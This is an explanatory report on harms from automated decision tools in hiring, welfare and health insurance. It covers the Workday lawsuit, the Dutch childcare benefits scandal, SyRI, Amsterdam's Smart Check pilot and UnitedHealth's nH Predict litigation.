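How often screening models make the same errors also depends on whether they can abstain. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When these three had to make a choice, they agreed on more than 75% of their errors, compared with 50% expected by chance. When models could abstain, agreement fell below the one-third expected by chance. Letting the software leave doubtful cases undecided may therefore reduce shared errors, provided that a recruiter then reads those cases.

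### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of shared screening software is a US lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has disabilities, sued in 2023. He alleges he was turned down 80 to 100 times through Workday's system, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The company denies the claims and says its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

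Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024. The main remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

Workday argued that it was only a software supplier. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, but accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She reasoned that the customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the complaint is true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the applicants still have to prove the delegation. If they do, someone rejected by 100 employers that use the same vendor could sue that vendor instead of each employer.

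In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a collective action for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. At that stage, she found it sufficient to allege that Workday applied one policy to all of them by using its AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. In June 2026 she let most of the claims under California law continue. One alleges that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy, which could harm people with disabilities or illnesses.

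In September 2026 the applicants asked to sue on behalf of much larger nationwide classes, which could include millions of people. They argue that Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. The case concerns three features: one compares CVs with job postings, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says that two different companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin is due to hear the request for nationwide classes in March 2027, according to Boursorama's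 *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

The legal argument resembles the technical one about correlated errors. If customers' settings differ as much as Workday says, one person's rejections by several employers may have no common cause. The court would then have to examine the tools separately, but this would not show that they were fair. Applicants also have difficulty proving that they belong to the age collective, because they must show that the AI actually processed their applications, and Workday and its customers hold most of the relevant records. Many applicants do not know that an employer uses such software, and experts cited by Boursorama suggest that this is one reason for the small number of lawsuits.

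### What UK recruiters do with the scores

Workday's defence relies partly on its customers' control over hiring decisions. The ICO looked at how much control employers exercise in practice, though not at Workday's customers in particular. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many of these employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

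The chapter on *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The recruiting manager was trained to review every score but concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though a person clicked the button. The chapter also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

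A manager who reads only the best-scoring applications can notice when the software overrates an applicant, but not when it underrates one. The employer does not learn of the mistake later either, because it never sees how the rejected applicant would have done the job.

Even modest review of low scores could make a large difference where employers share a model. In the earlier example, one model caused all ten employers to reject the same 30,000 qualified people. If a recruiter at each employer independently reversed just 20% of these wrongful rejections, only about 3,200 people would still be rejected by all ten. At 5%, the number would be about 18,000. For their judgements to be independent, the recruiters would have to assess the applications themselves rather than just follow the score.

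The ICO's evidence came from employers who volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them or examine what happened to applicants. Employers with worse practices may have been less willing to take part. The report is good evidence that human review is often missing from rejections, but it cannot show how many qualified people such review would save from being rejected. Many of the employers had not put in place the safeguards that UK law requires for solely automated decisions, because they did not think they were making such decisions.

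### The case for a common model

Separate human recruiters are not necessarily fairer than a shared model. They can be biased, tired or inconsistent, and an outsider can hardly inspect the reasoning of thousands of them. An auditor can test a shared model once, and the vendor can then correct it for every customer. Raghavan, who helped found the theory of monoculture, has since defended the practice against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion and conclude that the other objections are not decisive against it in general.

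Employers will usually hire somebody else, so the 30,000 people shut out by one model in the earlier calculation do not represent 30,000 lost jobs. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. Those who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when all the employers used one model, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work under a single model, but seven times as likely when employers chose at random. A single model may therefore help people who have time for only a few applications.

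However, the job satisfaction average leaves out everyone who found no work, and the simulation does not follow people from one job search to the next. If the same people are rejected each time, the harm to them accumulates. Long unemployment can use up savings, damage health and make the next interview less likely. Spreading the same number of rejections among more people would leave fewer of them unemployed for long.

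A single audit of a shared model can also miss disparities in particular positions. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Across all its positions, it recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% from white people. That passes the US four-fifths test, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, about 11% of them failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. Failing the test does not prove illegal discrimination, but an audit of the combined data would have missed the disparity. Auditors would need to check each use of a model and whether the same people are repeatedly rejected.

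To decide between the two views, researchers would have to follow the same applicants through employers that use different vendors or none, and measure the applicants' ability independently. Employers could interview a small random sample of the people their software rejected, without showing the interviewers the scores. If these people did as well as the recommended candidates, and other employers' tools kept rejecting them, the critics would have strong evidence. If independent recruiters turned down the same people just as often, the shared model would not be the main cause of their exclusion.

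The Workday case may reveal some useful records, but discrimination law covers only certain characteristics, so someone whom every model rejects because of an unusual career path may have no claim. pymetrics supplied its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

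## Dutch benefit systems: vulnerable families and sensitive data

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority, which also pays benefits, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over several years and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in January 2021. The software involved had an explicit input for citizenship. Much of the damage came from strict rules and from officials working without the algorithm, though critics often cite the scandal as an example of a discriminatory algorithm.

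### How the risk model chose families to check

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare from the government. The benefit covers up to 96% for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The government pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so a family may have to return some of the money even if nobody has made a mistake.

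From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority used software called the risk classification model to decide which applications for childcare and rent benefits needed a closer look. The model gave each new or changed application a score, using dozens of indicators such as the number of children in the family. Its developers had trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score.

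The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. Each month an official checked the 100 childcare applications with the highest scores, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) to fine the finance minister. The tax authority withheld payment until the official had dealt with the case, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A high score could therefore leave a family without the payment before anyone had found a mistake.

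From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told the Tweede Kamer that a high score on one indicator alone did not put anyone in the top risk category, but foreign nationality could make the difference in combination with others. In a hypothetical case, two applications each score 70 points on everything else, and the model adds five points if the parent is not Dutch. If the hundredth-highest score that month is 72, an official checks the foreign parent's application, while the Dutch parent gets her money without a check.

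The government's analysis also found that the model most often selected people who were single, had a low income and did not hold Dutch nationality. None of these characteristics makes an application incorrect, but past enforcement can make them look like signs of an incorrect one. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) argues that authorities have long watched poor and minority groups more closely, which distorts the records they use to train models.

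Suppose 10% of applications contain an error, whether the family is rich or poor, but officials have checked 40% of poor families' applications and only 10% of rich families'. They would have found errors in 4% of all applications from poor families and 1% of those from rich families. A model trained to treat unchecked applications as correct would rate poor families four times as risky as rich ones. The Dutch finance ministry said the citizenship indicator came from the findings of earlier checks, but conceded that it had no proper, objective justification.

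According to Amnesty International, officials were not told why an application had a high score. They could not tell whether the reason was an implausible number of childcare hours or the parent's nationality. An explanation would have helped with individual cases, but officials would still have struggled to see how unequal the selection was, because the pattern appeared only across many applications. The government told the Tweede Kamer that in November 2019, at the request of an advisory committee, the tax authority examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month and found that some groups were over-represented.

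### How small mistakes became large debts

A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim the whole benefit and stop future payments. A check by an official might not have done much harm if the consequences of a mistake had been proportionate.

The table compares two families who each spend €8,000 on childcare and make the same mistake.

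| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs reimbursed | 96% | 33.3% |
| Own contribution | €320 | €5,336 |
| Benefit received, all of which they must repay | €7,680 | €2,664 |
| Debt above €3,000 | Yes | No |

The poorer family owes nearly three times as much. If it failed to pay €160 of its own contribution, a proportionate recovery would be about €154, or 96% of the missing amount, while full recovery is 50 times that. For families with several children, debts over several years easily reached tens of thousands of euros.

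Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a minor error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the tax authority also assumed, without checking, that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and it did not let her repay in instalments. The tax authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster, so it refused plans to people with larger debts, who needed them most.

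Poverty made the debt larger and harder to dispute. Parents often could not contest the decision because the tax authority did not answer when they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing.

### The model, the law and the fraud teams

Removing the risk model would not have prevented all of this. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the tax authority used the model only when making provisional awards, not for checks after the benefit year ended. The tax authority demanded full repayment because it read benefits law strictly, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, accepted that reading until October 2019.

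The number of applications also suggests that the model was only one cause. At 100 a month for about 80 months, it would have sent officials about 8,000 childcare applications, far fewer than the tens of thousands of parents affected. This is only a rough guide to the model's influence, because the government later found that officials had also used the risk scores for other purposes.

Fraud teams also used nationality in their own searches. In 2014, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax authority retrieved additional data on all 6,074 Ghanaian applicants. Even if everyone in the alert had committed fraud, they would have been at most 2.5% of the people searched. The tax authority ran a similar search on 363 Bulgarian applicants. Between May 2018 and February 2019 alone, staff ran 213 database searches that retrieved applicants' nationality. The data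 protection authority found no evidence in these searches that nationality helped to detect organised fraud.

The model counted anyone with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, but the fraud teams' searches could select the same person because of the other nationality. O'Sullivan writes that the system penalised dual nationality, which is true of these human searches but not of the model's citizenship indicator. Someone who audited only the software would have missed the discrimination against Dutch citizens with a second nationality.

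Another well-known part of the scandal began when a fraud team became suspicious of a childminding agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority for its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in that case. Anti-fraud work also had to recover enough money to pay for itself, which gave officials a reason to pursue repayments even when the evidence of fraud was weak.

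The model still caused harm of its own, because it exposed foreign and low-income parents to more checks by an organisation that could ruin a family financially over a clerical error. If the organisation had reclaimed money proportionately, a wrongly selected family would mainly have suffered a delay in payment.

### Fines and compensation

The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 for three violations. The tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them, used nationality in the risk model, and used it to look for organised fraud. The regulator found the model and the fraud searches discriminatory as well as unlawful.

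The regulator did not object to every use of nationality. Although using it to predict errors could be unlawful, the tax authority needed some information about nationality to decide eligibility, because applicants must either be Dutch or live lawfully in the Netherlands. But a simple division into Dutch and non-Dutch could not show whether a foreign parent qualified. The regulator suggested a more precise indicator that combined nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality or a valid residence permit.

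Outside scrutiny was slow partly because the tax authority gave the regulator wrong information. It said in 2017 that it held no data on second nationalities and corrected this only in April 2019, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the state secretary for finance. She apologised to the parents and did not contest the fine.

In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority again, this time €3.7 million, over FSV, a fraud blacklist of about 270,000 people. The tax authority had no legal basis for the list, which contained wrong and outdated information and was not properly protected, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022). An internal investigation found that managers had told staff to consider people's nationality and appearance when judging the risk of fraud, as WTOP's *Record fine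 for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports. The blacklist covered suspected tax fraud as well as benefit fraud, so the 270,000 figure is not a count of the childcare scandal's victims.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. By 2025, roughly 70,000 had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many still had no decision on losses above €30,000, which have to be assessed individually, as under Robodebt.

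### Debt, lost homes and children in care

Families fell into debt, lost jobs and had to leave their homes when they could not pay the rent or mortgage. Amnesty International also lists mental illness and divorce among the consequences. Cancelling the original debt does not reverse these harms.

The most serious allegation is that the scandal caused parents to lose custody of their children. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands (CBS) counted 1,675 children of affected parents who had spent time in care between 2015 and 2021. Debt and eviction could plausibly have led to some of these placements, but the number alone does not establish the cause. Low-income and single-parent families have more contact with child protection services in any case, and they were also more likely to be caught up in the scandal.

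CBS therefore compared affected families with others that had similar recorded characteristics. Children in the affected families came into contact with child protection more often than Dutch children in general, but about as often as children in the comparable families. CBS found no evidence that the scandal had raised the average risk.

That result does not rule out harm to particular families. Suppose 4% of 10,000 children in comparable families go into care, and the scandal raises the rate to 4.3% among 10,000 affected children. That would mean 30 additional placements, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance, so a comparison might not detect it. Official records also omit much that affects a family's stability, such as help from grandparents. If affected parents started with more of that help, similar rates of care placement afterwards could hide harm. And if the comparison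 group included victims whom the government had not yet recognised, the two groups would look more alike than they should.

The CBS study is a good reason to reject the claim that the scandal explains all 1,675 placements. To determine whether the scandal contributed to a particular placement, someone would have to read the family's file and find out what the social workers and the judge knew about the family's debts.

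### SyRI: linked data and secret rules

The childcare model used data on people who had applied for a particular benefit. A separate Dutch system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system) linked records from many public bodies to look for welfare fraud and other offences. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

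The tax authority, municipalities, welfare agencies, police and other bodies could take part in a SyRI project. They chose a risk model and sent data to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes, linked the records and compared them with the model. The Bureau then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent those files to the Ministry of Social Affairs for further analysis. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, each of which could contain a large amount of information (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*).

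The government gave only a few examples of risk indicators. One was two people claiming to live apart while living together, since couples living separately can receive more benefit. Two others might suggest hidden wealth: a bank balance that rose sharply within a year, and a person having several garages and a history of owning several vehicles. Such signs can have innocent explanations. For example, a person may have owned several cars because the first two broke down.

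Six organisations, including human rights groups and a trade union confederation, sued the state. The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires any interference with private life to be necessary and proportionate, and the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance. The law allowed the use of almost any type of personal data and did not require the authorities to tell people that they had processed their data or filed a risk report about them.

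Secrecy was central to the outcome. The government did not disclose the exact risk model, the algorithm that applied it or the ministry's method for analysing suspicious cases. It withheld these details from parliament because it feared they would become public and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court did not get them either, so the judges could not verify that the intrusion was justified.

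The government's wish to keep some details secret was reasonable. If people knew the exact increase in a bank balance that triggered an investigation, they could stay just below it. But that risk does not explain why judges could not examine the system in confidence, or why the law could not describe the kinds of facts that justified suspicion. Someone wrongly flagged under SyRI might never learn of the risk report and so be unable to correct it.

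The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for example against people with low socio-economic status or a migration background. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated. But the authorities had used the system only in poor neighbourhoods, so everyone it wrongly flagged would have lived there, even if its error rates were the same for every group.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the judgment did not prohibit automated fraud detection in general. The court also left open whether SyRI made fully automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It held that a risk report had a significant effect on the person concerned, even without a legal effect. A score can therefore interfere with someone's rights before an official makes a formal decision.

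### Why deleting a sensitive field is not enough

The tax authority stopped using citizenship in its childcare risk model in October 2018, but other fields could still act as proxies for nationality and take over its role in the score. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government explained that when staff removed one indicator, the effect of related indicators changed, which produced different scores.

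In a hypothetical group of 10,000 benefit applicants, 8,000 are Dutch and 2,000 are foreign. 60% of the foreign applicants and 10% of the Dutch ones have moved house recently, and the software flags everyone who has moved. It flags 1,200 foreign applicants and 800 Dutch ones. Foreigners make up 20% of applicants but 60% of those flagged, although the software has no information about nationality.

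Deleting the address history might only shift the effect to another field, such as how long a person has paid tax in the Netherlands. Removing every field connected with nationality could leave too little information for a useful prediction. Some fields are also legitimate evidence, since an agency may have to check an address to find out whether two people live together. Designers have to assess how much each field helps to find real errors and how unequally it spreads false suspicion across groups.

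Answering the second question requires the sensitive data. If the agency in the example had never recorded nationality, it could not have discovered that 60% of the flagged people were foreign. It could have truthfully said that its software did not use nationality, but it would not have known whether the software disadvantaged foreigners.

In May 2018 the Dutch tax authority's benefits system held records of 1.4 million people with dual nationality, but the authority could not establish how many of them were Dutch citizens who had applied for childcare benefit. It finished deleting Dutch citizens' second nationalities in June 2020. It had to delete them because it had no lawful reason to keep the data for its ordinary work, but the deletion also removed one way to measure how the fraud searches had affected dual nationals.

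### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications that needed further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025, after the city gave them access to the model and its test results.

Smart Check used 15 features, including whether the applicant had applied for benefits before, the total value of their assets and the number of addresses on record. The city left out nationality, gender, age and obvious proxies for them, such as postcodes. It chose a model that shows how much each feature adds to the score, so caseworkers could see why the software had flagged an application, while officials using the childcare model could not.

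The developers then tested the model using the sensitive data they had kept out of it. They compared how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups, and found that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often, even though it did not use nationality or postcodes.

A city can measure such a disparity in more than one way. For example, a model might check two groups of 1,000 applicants, in which 100 people in group A and 300 in group B have submitted incorrect information. In both groups, it flags 80% of the incorrect applications and 10% of the correct ones, so an innocent applicant has the same chance of being flagged in either group. But the model flags 80 incorrect and 90 correct applications in group A, compared with 240 and 70 in group B. More than half of the flagged people in group A are innocent, but less than a quarter in group B. When the groups have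 different rates of real errors, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both measures, so the city has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more.

Amsterdam tried to reduce the bias by reweighting its training data, which means giving some past cases more influence than others. The table shows a standard way to do this, with invented figures for 1,000 past investigations.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
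|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, problem found | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |
| Foreign, no problem | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |
| Dutch, problem found | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
| Dutch, no problem | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |

Investigators had found problems in 50% of the foreign cases and 30% of the Dutch ones. After reweighting, the rate is 38% for both, so the model is less likely to treat a proxy for nationality as a sign of risk. The developers need each past applicant's nationality to calculate the weights, but they don't need new applicants' nationality to use the finished model.

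Reweighting made Smart Check's results more equal in tests on past data. But in a live pilot in 2023, the bias changed direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

One likely reason is that the model was trained on past investigations, which covered people already selected for investigation. New applicants were a different population, so a correction that worked for the first group could overshoot in the second. Correcting for nationality also does not guarantee fairness between men and women. A developer can test for both, but comparing more groups leaves fewer people in each, which makes it harder to distinguish bias from chance.

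The pilot shows that careful design and good results on old data are not enough to justify using a welfare model, though it does not prove that a fair one is impossible. Amsterdam discovered the problem by testing the model on real applications, and it was willing to stop. The Dutch tax authority used its risk model for more than six years before stopping.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had objected to the project from early on and questioned whether the city should use an algorithm to look for suspicious claimants at all. O'Sullivan similarly argues that a model with balanced error rates can still do harm if the policy behind it is punitive. Even if the childcare model had selected Dutch and foreign parents equally, a family could still have lost its entire benefit over a missing signature. But caseworkers can be biased too, and the city would need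 to measure their bias before it could say applicants were better off without the model.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European law now allows some testing of this kind. The GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. Amendments in 2026 extended the exception to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk.

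An organisation may use the data only if they are strictly necessary for the purpose and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice. It must also restrict access, keep the data secure, avoid passing them to others and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The tax authority would not have met these conditions, because it used nationality to select people for checks.

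Nationality is not one of the GDPR's special categories, although it can reveal or stand in for ethnic origin. An agency may therefore be able to test for bias by nationality under the ordinary data protection rules, but it would need the AI Act's exception or another legal basis to test by ethnicity. Even with a legal basis, many agencies have no record of applicants' ethnicity, and people who have suffered discrimination may not want to give that information to the agency that investigates them.

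One solution is for a separate body to hold the sensitive data. A statistics office could link an agency's list of flagged applicants to its own records of their origin and return only group totals. Caseworkers would never see an individual's ethnicity, but the agency would learn whether its checks fell disproportionately on one group. This would work best for large groups, because totals for a very small group might identify individuals or mostly reflect chance.

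The tax authority still has to show that its current methods are lawful. In August 2025 the data protection authority asked it for a plan to test its selection tools against the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions, according to the Belastingdienst's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

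## Medicare coverage decisions: harm that a later correction cannot undo

The Dutch government could not undo an eviction by cancelling a parent's mistaken debt years later. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for medical care can cause lasting harm within days. Someone who needs daily physiotherapy after breaking a leg may weaken, fall at home and break something else before anyone reconsiders the refusal.

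Someone may have the legal power to cancel a decision but be unable to undo the harm it has done. If a patient pays a $500 bill and the insurer later refunds it, she has lost little. If she could not afford the treatment and went without it, the insurer can still reverse its refusal, but she has no bill to refund and may have missed the weeks when treatment would have helped most.

This difference matters a great deal in Medicare, the US government health insurance programme mainly for older people. Many members choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs under contract with the government. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before covering it. They also review care in progress and can stop paying for it.

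### Winning an appeal too late

Darlene Buckner had triple bypass surgery on 7 November 2023, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Her doctor wanted her to recover in a rehabilitation hospital or a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. UnitedHealth authorised neither, so she went home. A hospital caseworker appealed on 16 November and won the next day. But because Buckner had already left hospital, she needed a new referral, and she did not enter a nursing facility until 21 November. The plaintiffs say her condition deteriorated in the meantime. She went back to hospital on 29 November.

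No appeal system could reasonably have overturned the refusal much faster. Keeping the patient in hospital for one more night, until the appeal was decided, would probably have helped her more than any faster appeal. The plaintiffs have not proved that the delay caused her complications, which can also follow heart surgery when the aftercare is good.

Whether a harm is reversible can also depend on the patient's savings. UnitedHealth stopped covering nursing care for Gene Lokken, aged 91, in July 2022. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for the care until he died a year later. An insurer could in principle refund the total of roughly $150,000. Frank Perry could not afford to pay, so he went home in May 2023 before he was medically ready, according to the complaint. He fell the next day and several more times that summer. One fall caused bleeding around his brain and put him in hospital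 for six weeks. A refund would not help Perry, because he never bought the care.

### How nH Predict estimated a patient's stay

The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital and when they should go home.

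The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth treated this estimate as a limit on coverage. They say managers set a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Even then, a caseworker who allowed one patient five extra days would have to offset them by sending others home earlier than predicted.

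An estimate of how long patients need care can be accurate on average and still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose five patients with similar records need 8, 12, 15, 20 and 45 days of care. If the insurer stops paying at the average, 20 days, the last patient still needs 25 more days of care. The records may also understate need, because some past stays may have ended when the insurer stopped paying.

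UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physiotherapists and other licensed professionals) can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who, the company says, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

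The company also says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, and that it does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals. If so, the tool played no part in the refusal Buckner received that November. The case of a patient whose nursing facility stay UnitedHealth cut short would be a stronger test of the plaintiffs' theory.

Even by the company's account, the tool could affect coverage. Coordinators use its estimates to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. An estimate that is too short could lead to an earlier review, and a physician may end coverage at each review. How well the physician protects the patient depends on how thoroughly she examines the case, which a later section discusses.

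UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to a Senate investigation cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The increase warrants investigation, but naviHealth took over the reviews when the tool came into use, so the software, stricter reviewers or both could have caused it.

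### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the main question is whether it kept that promise. A trial could therefore establish who made the decisions without establishing how accurate nH Predict was. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, workings and expected savings, but not its data, rules or source code.

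Medicare patients must normally go through every level of appeal before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. They said completing the appeals was practically impossible because UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that reached the later levels. Glennette Kell, for example, received a second denial the day before she won her appeal against the first. At this stage Tunheim had to assume that such allegations were true, and he waived the requirement.

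He also found that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which the law defines here as "injury that cannot be remedied by later payment of the benefits requested". He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which the court found no such harm because benefits continued during the appeal. The legal test therefore depends on what happens to the patient while she waits, as well as on whether she can eventually win.

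Humana, another large insurer facing a similar lawsuit, criticised this reasoning in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025). It argued that appealing was not futile, because the patients suing it had won their appeals. It also cited a Supreme Court judgment to argue that Congress had weighed individual hardship from delay against other aims when it required people to appeal first. The first argument shows that insurers' decisions can legally be reversed, but Buckner also won her appeal and still had to wait for care. The second is harder to answer, because letting every patient go straight to court would slow the courts down too, but it supports protecting patients during appeals more than it supports ignoring what happens to them.

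The parties are still gathering evidence. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone in a similar position. She also set a date of about 6 December 2027, four years after the case began, for it to be ready for trial. Perry, Carol Clemens and William Hull were alive when the plaintiffs amended their complaint in April 2024, but by September 2026 their estates were suing in their place.

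A win might not compensate patients for their injuries either. One measure of damages the plaintiffs propose is the amount members overpaid for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Kell's premium was $130 a month, so even a refund of a full year's premiums would be $1,560, compared with the roughly $10,000 she says she spent on care. The plaintiffs also propose compensation for the breach of contract itself, which could be larger but may be harder to calculate for a whole class.

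### What the 90% error figure measures

The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on their allegation that insurers or federal administrative law judges reverse over 90% of the denials that patients appeal. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim direct knowledge. BenefitsPRO (2023), a trade publication, reported both figures, which are easy to confuse, when the lawsuit began.

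Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 decisions and refuses care in 100 of them. Ten patients appeal and nine win, so the insurer reverses 90% of the appealed denials but only 0.9% of all its decisions. If all 90 of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, there would be 99 wrongful denials, or 9.9% of decisions. The true rate is somewhere between 0.9% and 9.9%, and it cannot be worked out from the appeals alone.

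The figure also does not isolate decisions that involved nH Predict. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. Three of the plaintiffs, Kell, Clemens and Perry, lost most of their appeals to the independent organisations that review decisions to end a stay, which does not fit a 90% reversal rate. However, patients who won their appeals and got their care had less reason to sue, so these cases are not representative either.

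The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of plans people buy under the Affordable Care Act. The share is much higher in Medicare Advantage, though still low.

### How many denials go unchallenged

The most recent national figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy organisation, analysed data that insurers must report to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The numbers of appeals in the table are calculated from KFF's percentages.

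| Prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied, fully or partly | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed to the insurer | 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned, fully or partly | 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Never appealed | 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

Patients and doctors did not appeal about 3.6 million of the 4.1 million denials. Insurers upheld roughly 90,000 of those that were appealed, so about 3.7 million denials stood.

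The 80.7% overturn rate cannot be assumed to hold for all denials, because people do not choose at random which ones to appeal. Doctors are more likely to spend time on strong cases, which would make the rate among appeals too high for denials in general. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal. KFF also points out that an insurer may overturn a denial because the original request lacked a document. In that case, the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had, though the patient still had to wait.

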